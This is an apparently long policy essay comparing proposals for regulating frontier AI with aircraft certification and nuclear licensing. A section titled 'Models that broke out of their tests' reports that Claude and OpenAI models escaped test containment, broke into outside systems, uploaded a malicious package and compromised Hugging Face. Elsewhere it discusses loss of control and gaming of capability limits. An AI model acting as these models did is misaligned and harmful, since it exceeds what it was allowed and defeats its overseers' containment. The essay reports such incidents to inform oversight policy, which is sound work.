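The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every calculation, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known failure of this arrangement.

In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a new Airbus model that used less fuel. It responded by fitting larger engines to the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, so it could apply to amend the old certificate instead of seeking a new one. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots who already flew earlier 737s. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training.

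The new engines tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push it down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing judged that an unwanted activation in normal flight would be "major", two classes below catastrophic, so the rule against single failures did not apply. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds, but in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic.

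Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful and let it act at lower speeds. Two Boeing pilots concealed this from the FAA officials who decided on training, as Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement. The manuals did not explain the system to airline pilots. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, after Boeing had sold thousands.

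In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading led MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air flight repeatedly until it crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. The FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond. It estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the fleet's lifetime without a repair, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

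Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each engineer who acts on its behalf at a large manufacturer, and the law forbids managers to interfere with them. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, and the agency must review their assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the most important decisions. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) also extended to manufacturers the duty to look for hazards systematically. Even after the 2020 law, Boeing still had problems. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place.

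A similar approval system for AI could fail in the same ways. Once Boeing had classed the failure as "major", the rest of the process was not strict enough. AI developers make a comparable judgment when they decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and a regulator that accepted it without checking would repeat the FAA's mistake. Boeing also benefited from presenting a substantial change as an update to a familiar product, and an AI company that releases a new version every couple of months would be tempted to do the same.

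On the other hand, the law had required Boeing to document its reasoning, so investigators could reconstruct what had gone wrong. The FAA also had the power to ground the aircraft. Without certification, there would have been fewer records and nobody with a clear duty to act.

### What Amodei and Anthropic proposed

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (10 June 2026), Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which modern economies depend on but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He wanted an agency like the FAA to be able to block or reverse a release that did not meet high safety standards.

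Amodei had previously favoured laws that mainly required companies to disclose their tests and incidents. He argued that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules could have missed the worst of them. Anthropic had this problem with its own policy, where requirements that mattered little could take up 95% of the effort. He changed his position after Claude Mythos Preview showed that the risk to computer security was real. He added that future models might resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules.

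The same day, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a more detailed proposal written mainly for the US government. It would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The rules would address biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three risks worse.

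Each developer would write and follow a safety framework, and certify every year that it had done so. It would publish a system card with each significantly more capable model. It would also publish a risk report at least every six months, covering all its models, including any substantially riskier ones that only its staff use. It would have to report critical incidents within 15 days.

Within six months of the law passing, each developer would also have to bring in at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the full risk report, test the most capable models, question the company and publish a review. Companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. In time, a government agency could do the evaluations.

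Anthropic gives four violations that could lead the agency to act:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the company or stop it from releasing further models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

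Anthropic also suggests ways for lawmakers to limit this power. They could make the agency go to court for each penalty, with temporary orders for emergencies. They could allow it to act only on one of the four violations, not on its own view of the risk. They could also require it to treat equally capable models alike, and could give companies a fast appeal. These limits would make it harder for officials to punish a company for political reasons.

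### Where the framework falls short of a type certificate

An airliner cannot fly until the FAA approves it. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer could launch a model unless the agency overseeing AI stopped it. An evaluator would have to examine the developer's models regularly, but would not have to finish before a launch. At the pace of Anthropic's Fable releases, a model could be released and replaced between two risk reports.

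The FAA also decides for itself whether a design meets the rules, even if it relies on the manufacturer's staff for much of the work. If lawmakers chose the strictest limits in Anthropic's framework, the AI agency could not block a model on its own experts' judgment without a finding from the company or the evaluator. The standard, "significant risk of catastrophic harm", is also as vague as those in the companies' own frameworks because it gives no probability.

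The proposed incident reports are narrower than those in aviation's confidential system. They cover severe events, such as the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control that injures or kills someone. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test, nobody was physically hurt, and OpenAI would probably not have had to report it under this definition. Aviation's system exists to collect such near misses. It also lets pilots report their own mistakes, while the whistleblowers Anthropic would protect usually report an employer's misconduct. The framework also includes no independent body to investigate accidents.

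Anthropic's proposal would improve on aviation in one respect, by barring evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer. Boeing employees approved much of the 737 MAX.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days before Amodei's essay, has a different weakness. It would require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would run the evaluation once it had enough staff and expertise, but it could only recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to launch. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

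Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. An understaffed agency would let models through by default. OpenAI also wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI was ready, the state rules would disappear before a working replacement existed. Anthropic supports overriding state law only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

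| | Type certificate | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| When outsiders examine it | Before passengers fly | Regularly, but not necessarily before launch | Before public release, unless CAISI misses its deadline |
| Who examines it | The FAA and authorised staff of the manufacturer | An independent evaluator, perhaps later an agency | CAISI |
| Who can stop a release | The FAA, by withholding approval | An agency or court, after a violation | Nobody on the basis of the evaluation |
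| New versions | The FAA approves significant changes | New system card if the model is much more capable or has weaker safeguards | New evaluation above thresholds not yet set |

The two proposals would be stronger together. OpenAI's proposal would guarantee a government test before release but give the government no power to act on a bad result. Anthropic's would give the government that power, but the test could come after release.

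Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a third proposal in July. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he wants an industry-funded body under federal supervision, like the one that oversees US stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling a model. All three companies therefore accept, at least in principle, outside testing of frontier models before release.

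### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Critics suspect these companies of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to protect themselves from competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that stricter regulation would probably entrench Anthropic. Fortune reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had earlier accused people who publicised AI-powered cyberattacks of trying to regulate open-source models out of existence.

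Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. He pointed to exemptions based on revenue, training costs and model capability (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). The thresholds in Anthropic's framework do exempt nearly all start-ups, but they leave two problems.

One objection is that a company would face the full cost of audits and evaluations just as it became a serious competitor. Khan makes this point about OpenAI's blueprint, comparing the audits and evaluations to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. Anthropic already publishes system cards and regular risk reports, so its own framework would cost it less than it would cost a rival that does neither.

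The thresholds also create a safety problem. As under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, a developer below them would be exempt even if its model were as dangerous as Mythos. The FAA applies lighter rules to small aircraft because they carry fewer people, regardless of what their manufacturers earn. That reasoning supports an exemption for less capable models, but not one for developers with low revenue. This exemption matters most for open-weight models, because no agency could recall them after release.

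Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to read the details closely, but it does not show that the rules are wrong. Certification has not prevented competition in aviation, though Boeing and Airbus sell most of the world's large airliners. The cost of developing an airliner would keep most companies out even without certification, and the same is true of frontier models.

### Delays, China and immature tests

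David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, predicts that models would wait in long queues for approval while China carried on without the same constraints. He compares the idea to the DMV, the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences.

A review of five to nine years would be too long for a model that its developer replaces within months. But an AI regulator would have much less to examine if it looked only at a few catastrophic risks. METR had ten business days of access for its review of Mythos 5.1, so outsiders can review a model in weeks, although a short review will miss more. OpenAI's deadline would prevent indefinite delays, but it would also give companies a reason to submit models when the agency was busy. Extending the deadline when the evaluator needs more time would be safer than allowing the release.

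Kahn notes that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones. China has also required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment since 2023. These rules are mostly about content, so they do not show that China would delay a model because it could help make a biological weapon. Sacks's worry is reasonable if Chinese developers are close behind, but it supports quick reviews more than it supports having no reviews.

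The hardest objection to answer is that nobody yet knows how to test for some of these risks. Anthropic concedes that no mature system of independent evaluators exists. Khan notes that experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself, two of the dangers that most worry the companies. A regulator that relied on poor tests could approve a dangerous model and give the public false confidence in it.

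Aviation regulators began approving aircraft before their methods were mature. The United States issued its first type certificate in 1927, more than 50 years before the FAA adopted the one-in-a-billion figure. Regulators started with simpler rules and added to them as aircraft grew more complicated and accidents exposed gaps. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the criteria again, citing past accidents and the risks of new technology.

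An AI regulator could not wait for an engineered pandemic to expose the gaps in its rules. It could start with cybersecurity, where a test can show directly whether a model can break into a well-defended system. For other dangers, it could require developers to limit access to a model when the evidence is too weak to support approval.

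## The case for licensing and containment, as with nuclear plants

The approval rules that Anthropic and OpenAI proposed centre on models that a company offers to the public. Nuclear law applies much earlier, since under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 no American company may make, acquire, possess or use a reactor without a licence, even if it never sells anything. People who want similar rules for frontier models think the danger begins in the developer's data centre. They want an outside authority to decide who may train a model, how the developer must contain it, and when training may continue.

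### From construction permit to full power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American power reactors. Traditionally, a company applied first for a permit to build and later for a licence to operate. Since 1989 companies have been able to apply for both at once, but the NRC must still confirm that the finished plant meets the agreed criteria before workers load the fuel. An operating licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can extend it by 20 years at a time. Control-room operators need their own licences. The NRC bases inspectors at each plant and can order a plant to shut down.

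A nuclear plant must keep radioactive material in place even when something fails, so it has several layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth. Metal tubes seal in the fuel, a steel vessel surrounds the tubes, and a thick containment building surrounds the vessel. Emergency pumps cool the fuel if the normal ones stop. Local authorities have plans to evacuate people if everything else fails. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a valve stuck open, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the fuel melted. The containment building held, and very little radiation reached the public.

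A new reactor also reaches full power in stages. Operators start a chain reaction and run tests at up to about 5% of capacity, when the fuel gives off much less heat and a mistake is easier to contain. They then raise the power in steps, pausing at each one to compare the plant's behaviour with predictions. Engineers call this pause a hold point, because work can't continue until someone with the authority accepts the results.

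The NRC has often issued a separate licence for the low-power stage. It gave one to Diablo Canyon in California in September 1981, then suspended it two months later, after the owner found that engineers had used the wrong drawings to design some of the plant's earthquake supports. The plant did not get a full-power licence until 1984.

### One core damage accident in 10,000 years

Behrens and Özcan compare the risk limits used in several industries in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. For each American reactor, the chance of serious core damage should be below 1 in 10,000 per year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses these figures as goals when it judges its own rules and changes to plants, but does not write them into every licence. France's limit for core damage is ten times stricter. Britain relies less on numbers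 and asks operators to show that reducing the risk further would cost far more than the benefit justifies.

The United States has about 94 power reactors. If each barely met the first goal, the country could expect one core damage accident every 106 years. The second goal is 100 times stricter, so the containment building and other outer layers would have to prevent a large release in 99 of every 100 such accidents.

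The world's record is worse than the American goal. Cores have melted in five large power reactors (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Five is a small sample, and some of those reactors had old designs or weaker regulators. The three meltdowns at Fukushima also shared a cause. The earthquake of March 2011 cut off grid power, and the tsunami then flooded the emergency generators.

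Nuclear engineers estimate these probabilities much as aircraft designers do, from the failure rates of separate parts. In 1975 a government study led by Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, used the method on whole plants for the first time. It found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island four years later began with a small leak, and human error made it worse. The study was useful even though its totals were uncertain, because it showed which risks needed more attention. An AI developer could use the same method to study how its model's weights might be stolen or how a model might escape from a test, without claiming to know the chance of a catastrophe to within a factor of ten.

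### Insurance, peer inspection and safeguards

In the 1950s insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor, and manufacturers would not build reactors without more cover. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which added $500 million of government cover and capped liability at the total. Today operators pay for the cover themselves, and each plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. The pool comes to about $16 billion, and Congress would decide how to handle any damage beyond that.

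The nuclear liability pool gives each plant owner a financial reason to care about the others' safety, but its cap leaves the public to pay for the worst accidents. The pool would also be hard to copy for AI because there are few developers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected regulators to concentrate on five to ten companies. Ten companies would have to promise $1.6 billion each to match the nuclear pool, and an engineered pandemic could cost trillions.

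The Three Mile Island accident led to a second form of mutual supervision. In 1977 a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators had cut back the emergency cooling, as later happened at Three Mile Island, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators there. After the accident, the owners of American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each one. It grades the plants and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, but not with the public.

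Peer pressure was not always enough. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute had criticised the plant for years with little effect. After the shutdown, it told the owner's board that the managers were to blame, and the top executives left. Peer inspection might be even harder for AI companies, because rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. Most American electricity companies in 1979 had local monopolies, so they could share their methods without losing business.

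A separate set of rules is meant to stop civilian nuclear material from ending up in bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, sets safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and declare their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors compare those records with what they measure, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb.

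Supplier countries also control exports. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on what its members may sell and under what conditions. The system has failed at times. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials expected in the 1960s.

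### When manufacturers sold reactors at a fixed price

American companies once sold reactors much like any other industrial product. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private business and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting and regulating the industry. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of about $66 million, low enough to compete with coal. Westinghouse made similar offers. The two companies sold about a dozen of these "turnkey" plants, delivered ready to operate, and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them.

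The offers created a market. American utilities ordered dozens of reactors in 1966 and 1967, most of them without a fixed price. Manufacturers were scaling up faster than anyone could learn from the plants already sold. The largest commercial reactors running in the country in 1963 produced less than 300 megawatts. By 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority was ordering reactors of about 1,100 megawatts, and Oyster Creek, roughly half that size, would not start until 1969.

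Larger reactors also created a new safety problem. The AEC's advisers realised in the mid-1960s that a melted core in a large reactor might burn through the containment building. The building was therefore no longer a fully independent barrier, and safety depended heavily on the emergency cooling. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, much of the emergency water never reached the simulated core. The AEC's own researchers expressed doubts at public hearings in 1972 and 1973, and some said their managers had discouraged them from speaking out. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to the new NRC. Its promotional work went to another agency and later to the Department of Energy.

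Nuclear companies had licences and inspections throughout this period, but regulation still fell behind sales. Fixed prices gave manufacturers a reason to resist costly safety changes, and the AEC wanted the new industry to succeed. Frontier AI companies similarly offer larger or more capable models before they fully understand the previous ones. A licensing system for AI would need a regulator that is not also responsible for helping the industry grow.

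Nuclear power after 1974 also shows the risk of regulating too strictly. Tighter rules, high interest rates, poor management and weak demand made reactors very expensive, and utilities cancelled more than 100 orders. Many burned coal instead. Lucas Henneman and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2023 that pollution from coal plants had caused 460,000 deaths among older Americans between 1999 and 2020. More reactors would have prevented only some of these deaths, but a regulator that counts only the accidents it prevents will miss the harm caused by delay. Strict AI licensing could similarly slow progress in medical research or computer security.

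That argument is behind the recent American reforms. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its rules, and consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power along with safety. He also told it to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. A separate order created a pilot programme under which the Department of Energy, instead of the NRC, can authorise test reactors outside its national laboratories, though commercial power plants still need an NRC licence. Because the department also promotes nuclear power, the programme partly restores the combination of promotion and regulation that Congress ended in 1974.

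### Models that broke out of their tests

Possessing a frontier model can be dangerous too. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

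Anthropic published its own account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in September. The company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models also happened during internal tests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full hacking ability. They got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

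A rule about launches would not have covered any of these tests. To measure a dangerous ability, developers have to let the model use it, so testing can be one of the riskiest things they do. The same is true of nuclear plants. The Chernobyl disaster began during a safety test for which operators had disabled some protective systems.

Both companies had a layer of containment, and it failed. Under a nuclear-style licence, a developer might have to run hacking tests on machines with no physical connection to the internet, and have someone outside the test team check the set-up before each test. The first rule would have prevented Anthropic's break-ins even if the models had behaved just as recklessly. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes risks "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself", although the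 institute wants to develop good practice with companies rather than impose requirements. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, goes further and lists controls on training, internal deployment and "enforceable containment" among the gaps in the country's protection.

### Pacing as a hold point

In autumn 2026 the leaders of both companies began to propose limits on development itself. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. Pacing resembles a hold point for a nuclear reactor, which may run at one power level but needs permission to go higher.

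Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for a law in November. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access like an employee's. The law would also set speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their successors, and create a broader mechanism for controlling the pace of frontier development. Embedded evaluators would do much the same job as the NRC's inspectors at each nuclear plant, and Anthropic has already begun working with some evaluators. Amodei now thinks that developers need to slow down, but he rejects a halt to development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first.

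OpenAI's Pachocki called for an industry slowdown in September. On the same day, the company disclosed that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). In November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on capability limits and not cross them until researchers had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

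Pachocki would set the limits with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Researchers take the probability it gave to the token that actually came next and average the logarithms over a long text:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens, and a lower score is better. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports OpenAI's scores as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for more recent models. Pachocki says that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to appear below 0.8. If the scale uses natural logarithms, GPT-4 gave the correct token a typical probability of 40%, and a model scoring 0.76 would give it 47%. A small error in setting the limit could therefore let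 through a much more dangerous model.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded positively but had doubts about using perplexity as the measure. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race and Proposes Industry Slowdown* (2026), he objected that perplexity doesn't track a model's full range of abilities and that companies could game it. A limit on perplexity might also lead companies to put more effort into post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Anthropic prefers to compare several measures at once. Nuclear plant operators, by contrast, can read a reactor's power from instruments and lower it within minutes.

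A hold point also needs a test that the developer must pass before going on. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear operators must submit them to their regulator. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. AI developers have no method as reliable as the physics that reactor engineers use to predict full-power behaviour from tests at 5% power.

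The biggest gap is in who has the authority to decide. Diablo Canyon's owner could not decide for itself that the plant was ready for full power. Pachocki's limits would be an agreement among companies, at least at first, and the companies would lose money by observing them. Like Anthropic, he thinks that no company can safely slow down alone. OpenAI's pauses during Astra's development show that a developer can stop for a few weeks, but not that it would accept an outsider's decision to stop for a year.

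### Bills and proposals on the nuclear model

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed in 2023 that an independent body should license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. Their later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation would have to join the programme and hand over information on request, including model weights. Those that broke the rules would be fined at least $1 million a day.

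The bill is stricter than OpenAI's blueprint because a company could not deploy its model without complying. But it defines deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally. The Department of Energy has the expertise to test for weapons risks, but it also has a national programme to speed up science with AI, so Congress would again be asking one agency to both promote and police a technology.

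The policy paper *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes that government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The idea comes from the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and from biosafety levels. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish them. Federal examiners would work inside AI companies with full access to models and facilities, and would review safeguards during development. Companies that sell AI for high-risk military and intelligence work could face civil liability if they knowingly concealed serious risks.

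Such examiners might have noticed that Anthropic's test machines were online. But the paper neither requires a licence nor gives them the power to stop a training run. It also leaves the agencies to work out how to categorize models, which is the hardest technical question. The Department of Energy can categorize a nuclear facility largely by the amount and type of radioactive material inside, but nobody has an equally simple measure for a model.

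Other American politicians want to halt some AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In December Senator Elissa Slotkin called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models and building data centres. She also proposed a congressional committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946 (Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). The precedent is awkward because the 1946 committee became one of nuclear power's strongest supporters, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

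Belfield's plan is the most complete version of the nuclear model. Developers would first tell the government about planned frontier training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval before starting. They would also need permission to release a high-risk model. An International AI Agency, based on the IAEA, would check that each country enforced these rules. Countries that failed to enforce them would lose access to the most advanced chips under an agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

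The agency would monitor compliance, promote research and share the benefits of AI. The IAEA has the same double role of monitoring and promotion, which gives countries without nuclear weapons a reason to accept inspections. This role creates some of the same conflict of interest that the AEC had, but the case for it is stronger internationally because no world government can force a country to join.

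### Weights can be copied, but chips can be counted

Nuclear safeguards work because plutonium is a physical substance. If eight kilograms go missing, the records no longer match the stock. Someone who steals a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counts files will find nothing wrong. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and would fit on a portable drive. The thief could then make any number of copies, which is impossible with plutonium.

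A training run is also hard to identify from the outside, since a data centre training a frontier model looks much like one doing other work. Quartz (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that such runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the incentive to cheat on an agreement would be enormous. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, nevertheless drew some hope from past agreements between bitter rivals to limit nuclear weapons.

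Belfield proposes tracking chips instead of weights. A frontier training run needs huge numbers of advanced chips, and many of the steps in making them can each be done by only one to three companies in the world. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could visit the largest data centres, or send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, which would fail to answer in time if they were busy with an undeclared run. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development.

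Chip controls are better at preventing the first dangerous model than at dealing with copies of it, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one. They would also weaken if better methods let developers train with fewer chips, as Belfield acknowledges. A regulator would have to decide on an open-weight model before its weights are published.

In one way a model is easier to control than a reactor. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, which is why the cores at Fukushima melted although the reactors had shut down. A model stops when its servers do, provided no copy is running elsewhere. Protecting the model's weights would therefore be the most important condition of a nuclear-style licence. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for weights, the third of which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. When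 Belfield wrote in 2024, no company had reached the third level.

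## Whether launch dates and marketing weaken safety testing

A frontier AI company usually decides for itself when its safety tests are finished, often after it has chosen a launch date, briefed journalists and let some customers try the model. Critics raise two separate objections, that the company is advertising a hazardous product and that a date fixed in advance can cut testing short. Experience in older industries suggests that advertising does little harm as long as someone other than the company decides when the product is ready.

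### Advertising an airliner, a drug and a model

Boeing began selling the 777X airliner at the Dubai Airshow in November 2013, with 259 orders and commitments, and planned to deliver the first one in 2020. It displayed the aircraft at the same show in 2021, still uncertified for passenger service. The FAA lets a manufacturer fly a new design for sales demonstrations under an experimental certificate, but not carry paying passengers. In October 2025 Boeing put off the first delivery to 2027 and took a charge of $4.9 billion. It had strong commercial reasons to keep to its date, but it could not declare the tests complete itself and start deliveries. The 737 MAX showed that this protection fails when the regulator leaves too much of the judgment to the manufacturer.

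American drug law also bars a company from promoting a drug as safe or effective for the use under study until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, although the company may publish trial results and discuss them with scientists and journalists. Patients don't have engineers to question the company's figures or lawyers to write penalties into a contract, as an airline buying from Boeing does, and they may be desperate enough to believe an advertisement.

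Like patients, most people who use a frontier model cannot check the safety claims made about it. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduced the model as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", where "aligned" means that it acts as its developers and users intend. As evidence, OpenAI cited a test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The post put Sol's failure rate at 48%, but two days earlier OpenAI had put it at 56% in what appears to be the same kind of test.

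A rule like the one for drugs would let OpenAI describe Astra's abilities and publish its test results, but not promote the model as safe until an outside body had accepted the evidence. This would be a small burden on companies, though somebody would have to create the outside body first. It would also do little to prevent misuse, because criminals could still read in the launch post that Astra scored 100% on a test of building cyberattacks. Removing the score would keep it from defenders as well. Whether OpenAI had enough time to test Astra before launch matters more than how it promotes the model.

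### What is public about the main launches of 2026

Postponing a launch becomes harder as the date approaches. Before Astra came out on 3 September, OpenAI had sent launch materials to the press, and at least one software company had tested the model so it could add it to its own product on launch day. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a closed press briefing with those words. If a company finds a serious fault after such preparations, postponing the launch will disappoint many people.

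The table shows how much is public about six launches. OpenAI dated both of its system cards, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), to launch day. Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached ChatGPT's business tools, OpenAI's coding tool and outside developers at the same time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that the model came with stricter safeguards, which might hamper some security testing.

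Less is clear about the others. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a public list whose newest entry dates from 5 November, includes a card for Gemini 4 Argon but none for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic was comparing Gemini 4 Carbon with its own models by 9 November. Google may have published the missing card later or elsewhere. Meta, which introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October, has promised to publish reports on its risk assessments, its reasons for releasing models and the limitations it is still working on. In December, the researcher Sebastian Raschka ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the best model with downloadable weights.

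"Unconfirmed" covers both what a company has kept private and what it may have published somewhere less prominent.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Event | System card the same day | Outside testers and their time | Limits on access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Online announcement | Yes | METR (findings dated 23 September) and Britain's AI Security Institute; length of access unconfirmed | Fable open to all, with filters; Mythos by application |
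| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Closed press briefing | Yes | AI Security Institute and Apollo Research; length of access unconfirmed | Selected organisations first, then paying customers; advanced hacking abilities for a small group |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Online announcement | Yes | Unconfirmed | Paying customers and developers at once, with stricter safeguards on hacking |
| Gemini 4 | Unconfirmed; Argon's card dated 13 October | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
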